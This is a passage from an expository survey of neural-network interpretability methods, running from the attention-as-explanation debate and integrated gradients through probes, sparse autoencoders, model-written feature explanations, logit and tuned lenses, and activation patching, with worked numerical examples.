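Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept that the correlations are weak but object to the experiment with altered attention weights. The parts of the network that calculate these weights are trained together with the rest of it, but Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each example, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

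They ran four tests of their own, using recurrent networks that sort texts into two classes. First they gave every word the same weight. This hardly affected performance on two news datasets, so attention contributed too little there for its weights to explain anything. Next they trained networks from different random starts to see how much attention normally varies. On hospital records labelled for diabetes, it varied a lot between runs for patients without the disease, which makes the altered weights less surprising.

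Another test used the recurrent network's attention weights in a simpler network that processes each word without its context. If the weights reflect which words matter, they should help this network too. On IMDB film reviews, the simpler network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, and 0.905 with the recurrent network's weights.

Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to imitate the original's outputs while using attention weights as different as possible. The networks could do this, but their weights couldn't differ as much as when Jain and Wallace changed them example by example. When Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the new weights to the simpler network, its score on the film reviews fell to 0.700. On diabetes records it scored 0.503, compared with 0.753 with the original weights. On anaemia records, however, the scores were nearly identical.

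So the original attention weights usually contain useful information about the words, but a network can reach the same outputs with other weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains an output depends on what someone wants from an explanation. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, while a faithful one describes how the network reached its output. Attention may provide a plausible explanation, but their results are a reason not to treat it as the only faithful one.

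They left question answering to later work, but point out that the critics' argument may be harder to make there. Shuffling the weights affected the answers to the CNN questions considerably. In Jain and Wallace's question-answering examples, the altered weights often moved to another occurrence of the right word. The detention passage mentions detention several times, so a map that highlights the word in the last sentence instead of the first would look different but support the same answer.

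None of these experiments used BERT, which has many attention heads in every layer and so produces many attention maps for each question. Its heads combine states that earlier layers have already mixed, so the problem Jain and Wallace identified in recurrent networks could also arise in BERT.

The dispute is unresolved. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants to know which words mattered would use attention when attribution methods exist for that purpose. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022), Akula and Zhu studied tasks where attention agrees with other measures of importance, and concluded from experiments with people that it still doesn't work as an explanation. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) expected no resolution soon. As in the work on text in images, a map can help researchers choose which heads to disable,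 but it doesn't show what would happen without them.

### Integrated gradients

Attribution divides the credit for one answer among the input words. The gradient is one way to do this, but it can miss a word that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as an input *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, although setting *x* to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

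Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input *x* with a baseline *x′* that stands for the absence of information. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

*F* is the network's output, such as the probability of an answer, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. A program approximates the integral by adding up gradients at 20 to 300 points.

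For text, the numbers $x_i$ are the entries of the word embeddings, and a word's attribution is the sum of its entries' attributions. Most points on the line are not the embeddings of any word, but that matters less here than in input optimisation, because the line ends at the real question and the program uses the points in between only to calculate gradients. Nobody has to turn them back into words.

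The baseline is a list of zeros, which isn't a word either. Sundararajan and colleagues justify it by noting that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a word with no importance at all would have an embedding of zero. But the network never saw such inputs in training, and its gradients at those inputs still affect the scores.

The method also has trouble with the relation between the two texts, which is what makes question answering difficult. A simpler version of the matching neuron has one number *q* for the question and one number *p* for the passage, and its output is *qp*. If both are 1, the output is 1. With a baseline of zero for both, each gets an attribution of 0.5. If the baseline sets *q* to zero but keeps *p* at 1, the question gets 1 and the passage gets 0. Neither result shows that the output depends on the two together. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge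 that their method doesn't address interactions between inputs.

They argued for integrated gradients partly on the grounds that it is the only method of its kind that satisfies certain reasonable requirements, such as treating interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, but they prove that the method is unique under four other sets of requirements. *IG2* (2024), which introduces a competing method, shows a practical problem with integrated gradients, which gives high scores to every question word, such as "what" or "who", even when the word reveals little about the type of answer.

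### Networks that ignore most of the question

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) used integrated gradients to look for weaknesses in three question-answering networks, one each for images, tables and passages. Their baseline was an empty question with the image, table or passage left in place. For the detention question, this method would score how much each question word, such as "punishment" or "UK", raised the probability of "detention". If "punishment" scored close to zero, the network might give the same answer when "punishment" was replaced with "sport", which anyone could test.

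They ran similar checks on the image network. When asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?", it correctly answered "very". The words with high attributions included "how" and "bricks", but not "symmetrical". When they replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical", the network still answered "very". They also replaced the subjects of questions with nouns that usually had low attributions, such as "tweet" and "childhood". After this change, the network gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

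The network kept more than half of its accuracy with every word except "color" deleted from all the questions. It kept 44.3% even with no question at all, because many answers are easy to guess from the image.

Mudrakarta and colleagues then added phrases that don't change a question's meaning. Some phrases used words with high attributions, such as "in not many words", and others used words with low attributions, such as "answer this". The table shows each network's accuracy, counting a question as correct only if the network answered it correctly with every phrase in the group.

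| Network | Original questions | Phrases with low-attribution words | Phrases with high-attribution words |
|---|---|---|---|
| questions about images | 61.1% | 46.9% | 19% |
| questions about tables | 33.5% | 27.1% | 3.3% |

The difference between the last two columns is evidence that the attributions identify words the networks depend on. This is stronger evidence than a coloured question that looks convincing, because the researchers used the scores to predict which changes would do damage.

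The table network also relied on how tables happened to be laid out. For "which nation earned the most gold medals?", one of its steps selected the first row, which worked only because the table was sorted by medals. When the researchers tested it on altered tables from earlier work, its accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%.

Of the three networks, the passage network has the task closest to BERT's, and the results for it are more modest. Earlier work had fooled such networks by adding a sentence to the passage that resembles an answer but doesn't change the correct answer. For a question about where Victoria ranks in Australia, the word "Australia" had a high attribution. Adding a sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand didn't fool the network, but replacing "New Zealand" with "Australia" in that sentence did.

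Mudrakarta and colleagues checked this pattern on 1,000 added sentences, 508 of which had fooled the network. Sentences that left out a noun or adjective with a high attribution fooled the network 37% of the time, compared with 60% for the rest. Attribution therefore helps to predict which sentences will fool the network, but far from perfectly.

*How much should you ask?* (2018) found a similar weakness with a simpler method. Question-answering networks could still answer correctly when the question was reduced to keywords with no grammar. The paper suggests that the dataset may be partly responsible. If "punishment UK Ireland" is enough to find the answer, training does little to make a network use the rest of the question.

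### Probes on large language models

Attention maps and attributions must be computed again for every question, but a probe, once trained, is a short calculation that can run on any number of texts. Researchers now use probes widely on large language models. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains them to predict, before a model writes anything, whether it will answer a question correctly. Each probe uses the hidden state from one layer at one of the last few tokens before the answer begins. The researchers compare different layers, token positions and penalties on large weights using examples held back from training.

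These probes are linear, like many in current use. A simple probe can be the better choice. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the simple probe was nearly as accurate as the more elaborate one and far more selective. *AdaptiveK* (2025) cites a substantial body of research in which linear probes connected a model's activations to its behaviour better than nonlinear ones did, including a study that used linear probes to find representations of place and time in Llama 2. A simple probe can also be easier to interpret, because its weights form a single direction in the hidden state.

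A simple probe can still learn something other than the property it is meant to detect. The most direct check is to test it on data that differ from its training data in everything except that property. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, then tested them on kinds of error absent from their training data. Most still worked. When the training and test sentences involved the same kind of error, accuracy was higher by an average of 14.0% at the critical words and 6.64% at the end of the sentence. The probes had therefore learned something general about grammar along with details of particular errors.

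Probes for language proficiency did much worse. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to predict how well people could write in a language they were learning. The score measures agreement with the real grades, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On texts from the same collections as the training data, the probes averaged 0.587, 0.141 above a simple baseline. On new collections they averaged 0.379, only 0.043 above the baseline. The paper concludes that the probes had tended to learn which languages and topics went with high grades. A control task with random labels for each word wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because the activations do encode language and topic.

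Probes have the same problem outside the laboratory. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes for Google's language models work less well when inputs change to very long texts or conversations with many turns. A probe trained on short questions like the one about detention may therefore need new training examples before it can work on a long conversation, even if the model and the property it detects are the same.

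## Large language models: corpus examples, sparse features and written explanations

A probe can only detect a property that researchers have already named and labelled. To find out what a neuron in a large language model responds to without guessing in advance, researchers usually search millions of tokens of text for the passages that activate it most strongly. A program shades each token by the neuron's activation, as Karpathy and colleagues did for LSTM cells, and a person reads the passages and looks for a pattern.

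Instead of a picture, researchers usually use passages of text shaded to show where the neuron activates. These take longer to interpret than a picture, and the pattern a reader finds may explain only part of what the neuron does.

### How many neurons make sense in two minutes

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) measured how often people could find a rule for what activates a neuron. Some of the researchers served as the raters. They typically saw 20 passages of a few paragraphs each and spent one to two minutes on a neuron. They marked it as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

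The study compared ordinary transformers with altered ones. In an ordinary transformer, the bending function acts on each feedforward neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a function that makes the neurons in a layer compete:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)=x\cdot\text{softmax}(x)$$

Each neuron's value is multiplied by its share in a softmax over the layer, so large values suppress small ones. For example, the values (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A single large value, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), stays almost unchanged, while an even spread such as (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. Researchers hoped that training would then give each meaning its own neuron.

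The raters judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from.

| Model size | Ordinary transformer | Altered transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% interpretable | about 60% interpretable |
| 64 layers (50 billion parameters) | 33% | 42% |

With 60 neurons per model, the gap at 64 layers comes to about five neurons, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the gain was smaller there. They suggest, among other explanations, that neurons in larger models stand for more sophisticated concepts, which a reader can't recognise in two minutes.

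The raters also differed in how many neurons they accepted. For ordinary models, one accepted about 20% and the other two about 40%, apparently because the stricter rater was less willing to ignore weak activations. In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues say they have become more pessimistic about the measure, because top examples only show whether a neuron has one meaning when it is strongly active. They had hoped this would be a good guide to the neuron's general behaviour, but further experiments made them doubt it.

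The raters also saw hardly any passages in which the rule applied but the neuron was inactive. They could still have labelled a neuron an "apple" neuron if it responded to only one in ten occurrences of the word. The percentages therefore show how many neurons a quick reader could find a rule for, and some of those rules are probably wrong.

### The tokens a neuron makes more likely

Text has one advantage over images for interpreting neurons. A language model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary, so researchers can also describe a neuron by the tokens it makes more likely.

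In a single-layer model, a feedforward neuron adds its fixed list of numbers to the hidden state, which the model then converts directly into token scores. Multiplying the neuron's list by a token's weights therefore gives the neuron's effect on that token's score, apart from a rescaling step. If the neuron's list is (2, −1) and the weights are (1, 0) for the fragment "xQ" and (0, 1) for "the", each unit of activation raises the score of "xQ" by 2 and lowers the score of "the" by 1.

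Elhage and colleagues used this method on a neuron in a one-layer model whose top examples were all in base64, which encodes data as a jumble of letters and digits and often appears in web addresses. The neuron raises the scores of mixed-case fragments that rarely occur in words and lowers the scores of common English words. This makes the model likelier to predict more base64 after base64 text. The output weights weren't used to choose the examples, so they are a separate check on the rule the examples suggest.

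Sometimes the passages make sense only when we also know how the neuron affects the output. One neuron in a larger model is active on the token "n" and raises the score of "app", which helps the model to write "nappies" as "n", "app", "ies". Someone who saw only a highlighted "n" in every passage would struggle to work out what the neuron does. Elhage and colleagues found neurons like this in late layers. Neurons in early layers often do the reverse, combining tokens into words, or they distinguish different uses of one token. Three early neurons respond to "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, and none responds to the English word. The researchers found more abstract neurons in the middle layers, including one that responds to numbers only when they count people.

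They call this order preliminary. It is based on neurons they happened to find in the altered models, and they had made almost no progress on early layers in ordinary ones. The calculation is also less conclusive in a deep model, because an early neuron's output weights show only its direct effect on the tokens, not its effect through later layers.

### When the rule depends on the corpus

A neuron's apparent meaning can depend on which collection of text researchers search. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron that appears to respond to a different simple pattern in each of several collections. Among trivia questions, the sentences that activated it most were related to song lyrics. In Wikipedia they were about historical events, and in books they were about taking something out of a container.

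The paper traces this partly to the corpora, each of which covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 9 on song lyrics, 7 on dates and 5 on containers. The top 20 passages are all lyrics if the corpus has plenty of them, and all about dates if it has none. Searching the model's own training data removes the arbitrary choice of corpus, but lyrics would still fill the top 20 and hide the neuron's response to dates and containers.

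The same illusion appears with linear combinations of neurons. A clear pattern in the top examples for a direction in BERT's activations is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the network uses that direction.

Highlighting can also draw attention to the wrong token. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, one neuron's activation on "the" depends on the variety of English around it. Words like "colour" and "London" push the activation one way and "color" and "Texas" push it the other, but highlighting would mark "the". Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found this neuron without searching a corpus. The method uses the model's weights, with one sample text to set the scale, to calculate how much each token in the vocabulary would contribute if it appeared nearby. Sorting the tokens by contribution puts British spellings at one end and American ones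 at the other. The method uncovered hundreds of neurons that respond to the surrounding text, though only in the first layer, where tokens have not yet been mixed with information from their context.

Many current models use gated neurons, which complicate top examples further. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of the hidden state, *g* and *u*, and multiplies them after bending one:

$$a=\text{Swish}(g)\cdot u,\qquad \text{Swish}(g)=\frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

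Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into small negative ones. The activation is about 0.8 both when *g* is 1 and *u* is 1.1 and when *g* is −1 and *u* is −3, although the two hidden states may have nothing in common.

*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) therefore collects separate top examples for each of the four combinations of signs. Gerstner and Schütze demonstrate this on a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open language model. The neuron's output weights point towards the token "again". The most common combination, with *g* positive and *u* negative, accounts for 67.7% of its activations, and the next word is then usually an adverb like "meanwhile" or "instead". When both are positive, they found no obvious pattern. The link to "again" appears only when both are negative, which happens 17.34% of the time, for example on "once" before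 "again". An ordinary list of the highest activations would have come from the both-positive cases and missed this link. Gerstner and Schütze chose this neuron to demonstrate their tool, so it isn't clear how many other neurons have a pattern that such a list would miss.

### Superposition: more meanings than neurons

Polysemantic neurons seem to be especially common in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages that browsers send to websites. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

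Four neurons, for instance, can represent six features if each feature uses a different pair. The feature "Korean" might activate neurons 1 and 2, and "citations" neurons 1 and 3. Neuron 1 then helps represent three features and looks polysemantic, but the pair of active neurons still identifies the feature. This fails if two features occur together. When all four neurons are active, the cause could be the features for 1–2 and 3–4, or those for 1–3 and 2–4. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) points out that superposition therefore helps only if features are rarely active, because otherwise the interference cancels the gain.

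The altered transformers gave some evidence for this hypothesis. With the new bending function alone, they performed like models 30–50% smaller, as expected if the function prevented them from packing in extra features. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a step that rescales the layer's values, but rescaling also enlarges the faint, spread-out patterns that the function had just shrunk. The researchers suspect that some features pass through the layer as these patterns, which makes them harder to find than before.

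Bricken and colleagues later tried to eliminate superposition by allowing only one neuron in a layer to be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example in which a model has one neuron, either on or off, and must predict the next token in four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. Training minimises the cross-entropy.

- If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts that token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. The average cross-entropy is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
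- If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. The cross-entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing a language model's design would not give every neuron a single meaning, and turned to separating the features after training.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

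A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that describes the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. It has two parts. The encoder takes in the activations **x** of a layer and calculates how active each feature is:

$$\mathbf f=\text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf x-\mathbf b_d)+\mathbf b_e\big)$$

Here $W_e$ is a table of weights with one row per feature, and $\mathbf b_d$ and $\mathbf b_e$ are lists of constants. The ReLU sets negative results to zero, which switches most features off. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up the features' directions $\mathbf d_i$, each multiplied by its feature's activation:

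$$\hat{\mathbf x}=\mathbf b_d+\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf d_i$$

In the example with four neurons and six features, the encoder could add the activations of a feature's two neurons and subtract 1. If the neurons have the values (1, 1, 0, 0), the "Korean" feature gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The four features that share one neuron with it get 1 − 1 = 0, and the last one gets −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The decoder multiplies the direction (1, 1, 0, 0) by 1 and recovers the original values. But if "Korean" and "citations" occur together, the neurons have the values (2, 1, 1, 0). The encoder then gives those two features an activation of 2 and wrongly activates two others at 1. Rare features are easier to separate because they seldom occur together and so seldom interfere in this way.

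Nobody gives the autoencoder the features in advance. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions, while the language model stays fixed, to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\lVert\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the activations of all the features and is weighted by λ. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the feature activations smaller and the directions longer.

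The penalty favours directions that combine activations which occur together. Suppose two neurons always have the values (1, 1) on Korean text. The autoencoder could use one feature per neuron, each with an activation of 1, for a penalty of 2λ, or a single feature that points along both neurons, with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both options rebuild the activations perfectly, but the second has the lower penalty, so training tends to produce it.

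### From 4,096 features to millions

Bricken and colleagues tried this on a transformer with one layer and 512 feedforward neurons. They trained autoencoders of several sizes on 8 billion sets of activations and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. (Of these, 168 never activated on 100 million test examples, and they excluded another 292 that were extremely rare.)

One of the features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The Arabic share rises from 25% at the weakest activations to 98% above an activation of 5. Turning the feature off makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No neuron responds to Arabic in the same way. The neuron whose activations match the feature's most closely responds to a mixture of languages, of which Arabic is a small part. When the researchers trained a second model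 from a different random start, its autoencoder had a very similar feature, with a correlation of 0.91.

The researchers chose the Arabic feature because scripts are easy to check by computer. To find out how typical it was, one of them scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at passages from the whole range of activations, which avoided the main weakness of the earlier ratings. The median score was 0 for neurons, meaning he could not form a hypothesis, and 12 for features, on a scale where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. As with neurons, passages that activated a feature strongly fitted the hypothesis better than those that activated it weakly.

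To test whether the autoencoder was finding patterns in the model or only in the text, the team randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder on the shuffled model. The new autoencoder's features responded to single tokens, such as "span" or "file", or to passages with no discernible theme. Training the language model had therefore added structure that the text alone doesn't explain.

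It is harder to say how much of the layer the features capture. Replacing the layer's activations with the rebuilt ones worsened the model's predictions by 21% as much as removing the layer would have. A much larger autoencoder, with 131,072 features, reduced this to 5.5%. But larger autoencoders also split features into finer ones, and one had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. There may be no single correct list of the features in a model, and the features a reader finds depend partly on the size of the autoencoder.

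Seven months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic offered to the public. The blogger Willison (2024) reported that they had extracted millions of features, including one for sycophantic praise and another for sarcastic praise. These features are less closely tied to particular characters than a feature for Arabic script is, and they are much harder to test because no simple program can label every passage that contains sarcastic praise.

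### Do sparse features improve on neurons?

Results since then have been mixed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies in which methods trained on labelled examples often did better than sparse features on the same tasks. Gerstner and Schütze cite four 2025 papers for the broader point that sparse autoencoders don't always beat simpler methods. The two studies weaken the case for using sparse features when researchers already know what they are looking for. But the methods that did better had the advantage of labels, so sparse features may still be useful for discovering properties that nobody has labelled.

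Sparse features also have faults. The rebuilt activations never exactly match the originals, so the description misses part of what the model does. Features can also absorb parts of one another. A feature for words beginning with "a" might be inactive on "apple" because a more specific "apple" feature is active instead. The general feature then has exceptions that wouldn't show up in its top examples. Bricken and colleagues saw something similar in the Arabic feature, which was inactive on several instances of the prefix "al-" where another Arabic feature was active.

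Arora and colleagues questioned the starting assumption, that neurons are a poor basis for describing what a model does. They tested how few neurons or sparse features are enough to account for a model's choice of verb. After "The parents", Llama 3.1 8B should give "are" a higher score than "is". Let *m* be the first score minus the second. The researchers kept a small set *C* of neurons or features as they were, replaced all the others with their average activations, and calculated

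$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{model})-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the value when everything has been replaced. If *m* is 4 in the intact model, 0 with everything replaced and 3.6 with only *C* intact, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also did the reverse, replacing *C* and keeping the rest. If *C* really contains everything that matters, the same fraction should then be close to 0.

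They used four types of sentence, including harder ones like "The athlete that the managers like". They chose the set using 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40. They began with a version of integrated gradients to rank the candidates.

The sets were about 100 times smaller when the researchers looked for neurons among the activations inside the feedforward part than when they used the numbers that this part adds to the hidden state. Earlier comparisons had used these added numbers, which do not each pass through a nonlinear function. Baeumel and colleagues had used the same kind of numbers in BERT, so this result is another reason not to generalise from the strange vectors they found.

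When the researchers used integrated gradients, they still needed somewhat more neurons than sparse features. The gap closed when they switched to RelP, an attribution method that treats each nonlinear function as a straight line for the given input. About 200 neurons then gave almost perfect results on both tests.

Bricken and colleagues found that neurons are hard to read, and Arora and colleagues found that a few of them can account for a model's behaviour. These findings are compatible, because 200 neurons can account for a behaviour even if no one knows what each neuron means. The models also differ. Bricken and colleagues studied one with 512 simple ReLU neurons, while Arora and colleagues studied a modern model with gated neurons, which they think may pack in more features without losing sparsity. Their main tests cover a single point of grammar, so neurons may do worse on other tasks.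 But their result removes one reason for preferring sparse features, the belief that a behaviour is always spread across too many neurons to trace. It also suggests that anyone who proposes a new kind of sparse feature should compare it with the feedforward neurons, which Arora and colleagues say researchers had not done in recent work on tracing.

### Explanations written by another model

At two minutes per feature, a person would need nearly four years of uninterrupted reading to get through a million features, so researchers have used language models to do the reading. Bricken and colleagues followed a three-step method that Bills and colleagues had published earlier in 2023.

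1. A language model receives passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short explanation, such as "words for fruit".
2. A language model receives this explanation and new passages without the activations. It predicts the activation at every token, which the method calls simulation.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that the explanation is of no help.

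Suppose the neuron responds to fruit and, less strongly, to cars. The explanation mentions only fruit.

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "words for fruit" |
|---|---|---|
| apple | 8 | 10 |
| pear | 6 | 10 |
| the | 0 | 0 |
| ran | 0 | 0 |
| car | 4 | 0 |

The correlation for these five tokens is 0.87. Without "car", it would be 0.98. The explanation gets a high score despite leaving out one of the neuron's two meanings, so a score means little unless the reader knows which passages were tested. Bills and colleagues used a mixture of top examples and random passages. Bricken and colleagues point out that a sparse feature is inactive in most random passages, so this mixture mainly tests whether the explanation distinguishes very high activations from zero.

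In the researchers' own version, Claude wrote an explanation for each neuron or feature and then predicted its activation on every token in 60 nine-token extracts, making 540 predictions. Half of the extracts came from across the whole range of activations. The researchers compared the order of the predicted and real values, not their exact sizes. Claude predicted activations significantly better for sparse features than for neurons, which matched the human ratings.

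They also tested the explanations on the model's output. A language model was given an explanation and predicted whether the feature makes a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time on average for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This test is stricter in one respect, because the explanation was based only on passages that activate the feature. An explanation that also predicts the feature's effects is more likely to describe its role in the model.

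Later work has tried to get better explanations by generating more of them. For the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora and colleagues used descriptions that Choi and colleagues published in 2024. A language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions for each neuron, and Choi and colleagues published the one that let a specially trained simulator best predict the neuron's real activations. Picking the best of 20 raises the score, but the chosen description still won't mention the cars if none of the candidates does.

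Arora and colleagues' work shows that these descriptions are only partly reliable. When the model answered "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", 257 neurons had high attribution scores. The researchers chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Some descriptions fit only loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". When the researchers changed each group's activations, the model's answer changed as expected for five of the six groups. Changing the "state" group had no effect on the top answer, though its descriptions were as plausible as the rest.

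Optimised text can also expose a bad description, as Graham and colleagues' searches did for the feature whose description had misled GPT-4o. An explanation of a gated neuron based only on its highest activations would probably miss meanings like "again" in OLMo. Some tools now show more of the activation range. Transformer Debugger, which Gerstner and Schütze mention, shows passages from different levels of activation, such as the top 0.1% and the bottom 50%, next to explanations written by GPT-4.

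A more complete audit would replace all of a layer's activations with the ones predicted from the written explanations and measure how much worse the model gets. Bricken and colleagues considered this and calculated that the simplest version would have cost between 12,500 and 25,000 dollars at 2023 prices for 100,000 features and a single passage of 4,096 tokens.

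## Large language models: reading and changing internal states

Researchers can also study a language model's hidden state, the list of numbers it holds at each token, without explaining individual neurons or searching for text that activates them. Some methods convert the state into words. Others copy it into another run of the model, or add numbers to it, to see how the output changes.

A simple test case is the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which a model should complete with "basketball". Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, uses it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of invited responses to an Anthropic paper. According to Nanda, the model combines the two names at "Jordan" and adds facts about the person, such as basketball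 and Chicago, to the hidden state there. The word "sport" has not yet appeared, so the model retrieves many facts at once, then selects the relevant one in time for the last token.

### Reading a hidden state as words

A transformer gets its token scores, also called logits, by rescaling the last layer's hidden state and multiplying it by an output matrix, which holds the weights for every token. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does the same with the state $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

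$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell)=\text{norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, with output weights of (2, 0) for "basketball", (0, 2) for "golf" and (1, 1) for "the". Without the rescaling step, a final state of (2, 0.5) at the word "of" gives scores of 4, 1 and 2.5. The table shows the probabilities for this state and for two earlier ones.

| State at "of" | Numbers | basketball | golf | the |
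|---|---|---|---|---|
| early layer | (0.5, 1) | 19% | 51% | 31% |
| late layer | (1.5, 0.5) | 67% | 9% | 24% |
| last layer | (2, 0.5) | 79% | 4% | 18% |

At the early layer, the lens returns "golf". But suppose that on every prompt the later layers swap the two numbers and then add 1 to the first. The early state (0.5, 1) then always becomes (2, 0.5), so it already encoded "basketball". The lens returns the wrong word because it decodes the numbers as if they meant the same thing in every layer.

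Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found similar problems in real models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top word was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some words, and in most layers its average probabilities differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final probabilities of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differ by only 0.0068 bits.

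Their tuned lens corrects the state before reading it:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)=\text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)$$

In the example, *A* swaps the two numbers and *b* is (1, 0). For a real model, Belrose and colleagues train a separate *A* and *b* for each layer, so that the resulting probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better. The directions that most affected the tuned lens's output also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output, which suggests the lens and the model use similar information.

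However, training the lens to match the final output can make it show an answer too early. If states that represent Michael Jordan are usually followed by talk of basketball, the lens can learn to turn any sign of Jordan into "basketball", even in a layer where the model hasn't yet retrieved the sport. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), the Anthropic paper that Nanda was responding to, reports that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead in this way when a model uses an intermediate step it doesn't write out, and that even the plain logit lens was more useful for studying such steps.

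### Copying a state from one run to another

A lens shows what a state resembles, but activation patching tests whether the state affects the answer. Researchers first run the model on the prompt about Michael Jordan, the clean run, and save its hidden states. They then run it on "Tiger Woods plays the sport of", the corrupted run, but replace one hidden state with the saved state from the same layer and position. Let *m* be the score for "basketball" minus the score for "golf". The effect of the copied state is

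$$\text{effect}=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If *m* is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, and copying the state at "Jordan" over the one at "Woods" raises *m* to 1.5, the effect is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Repeating this for every layer and position maps where the relevant information is. If Nanda's account is right, the effect should be large at the name in the middle layers and at "of" in the late ones. Copying the final state at "of" always gives an effect of 1, because that state alone determines the next token.

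Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a version of this method on factual prompts. They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, then restored internal states from the uncorrupted run one at a time. Restoring the middle-layer states at the last token of the name had a strong effect on the model's answer, mostly through the feedforward neurons. This fits the idea that the model retrieves facts about a subject at the last token of its name. They then changed the feedforward weights in one of these layers to replace one fact with another.

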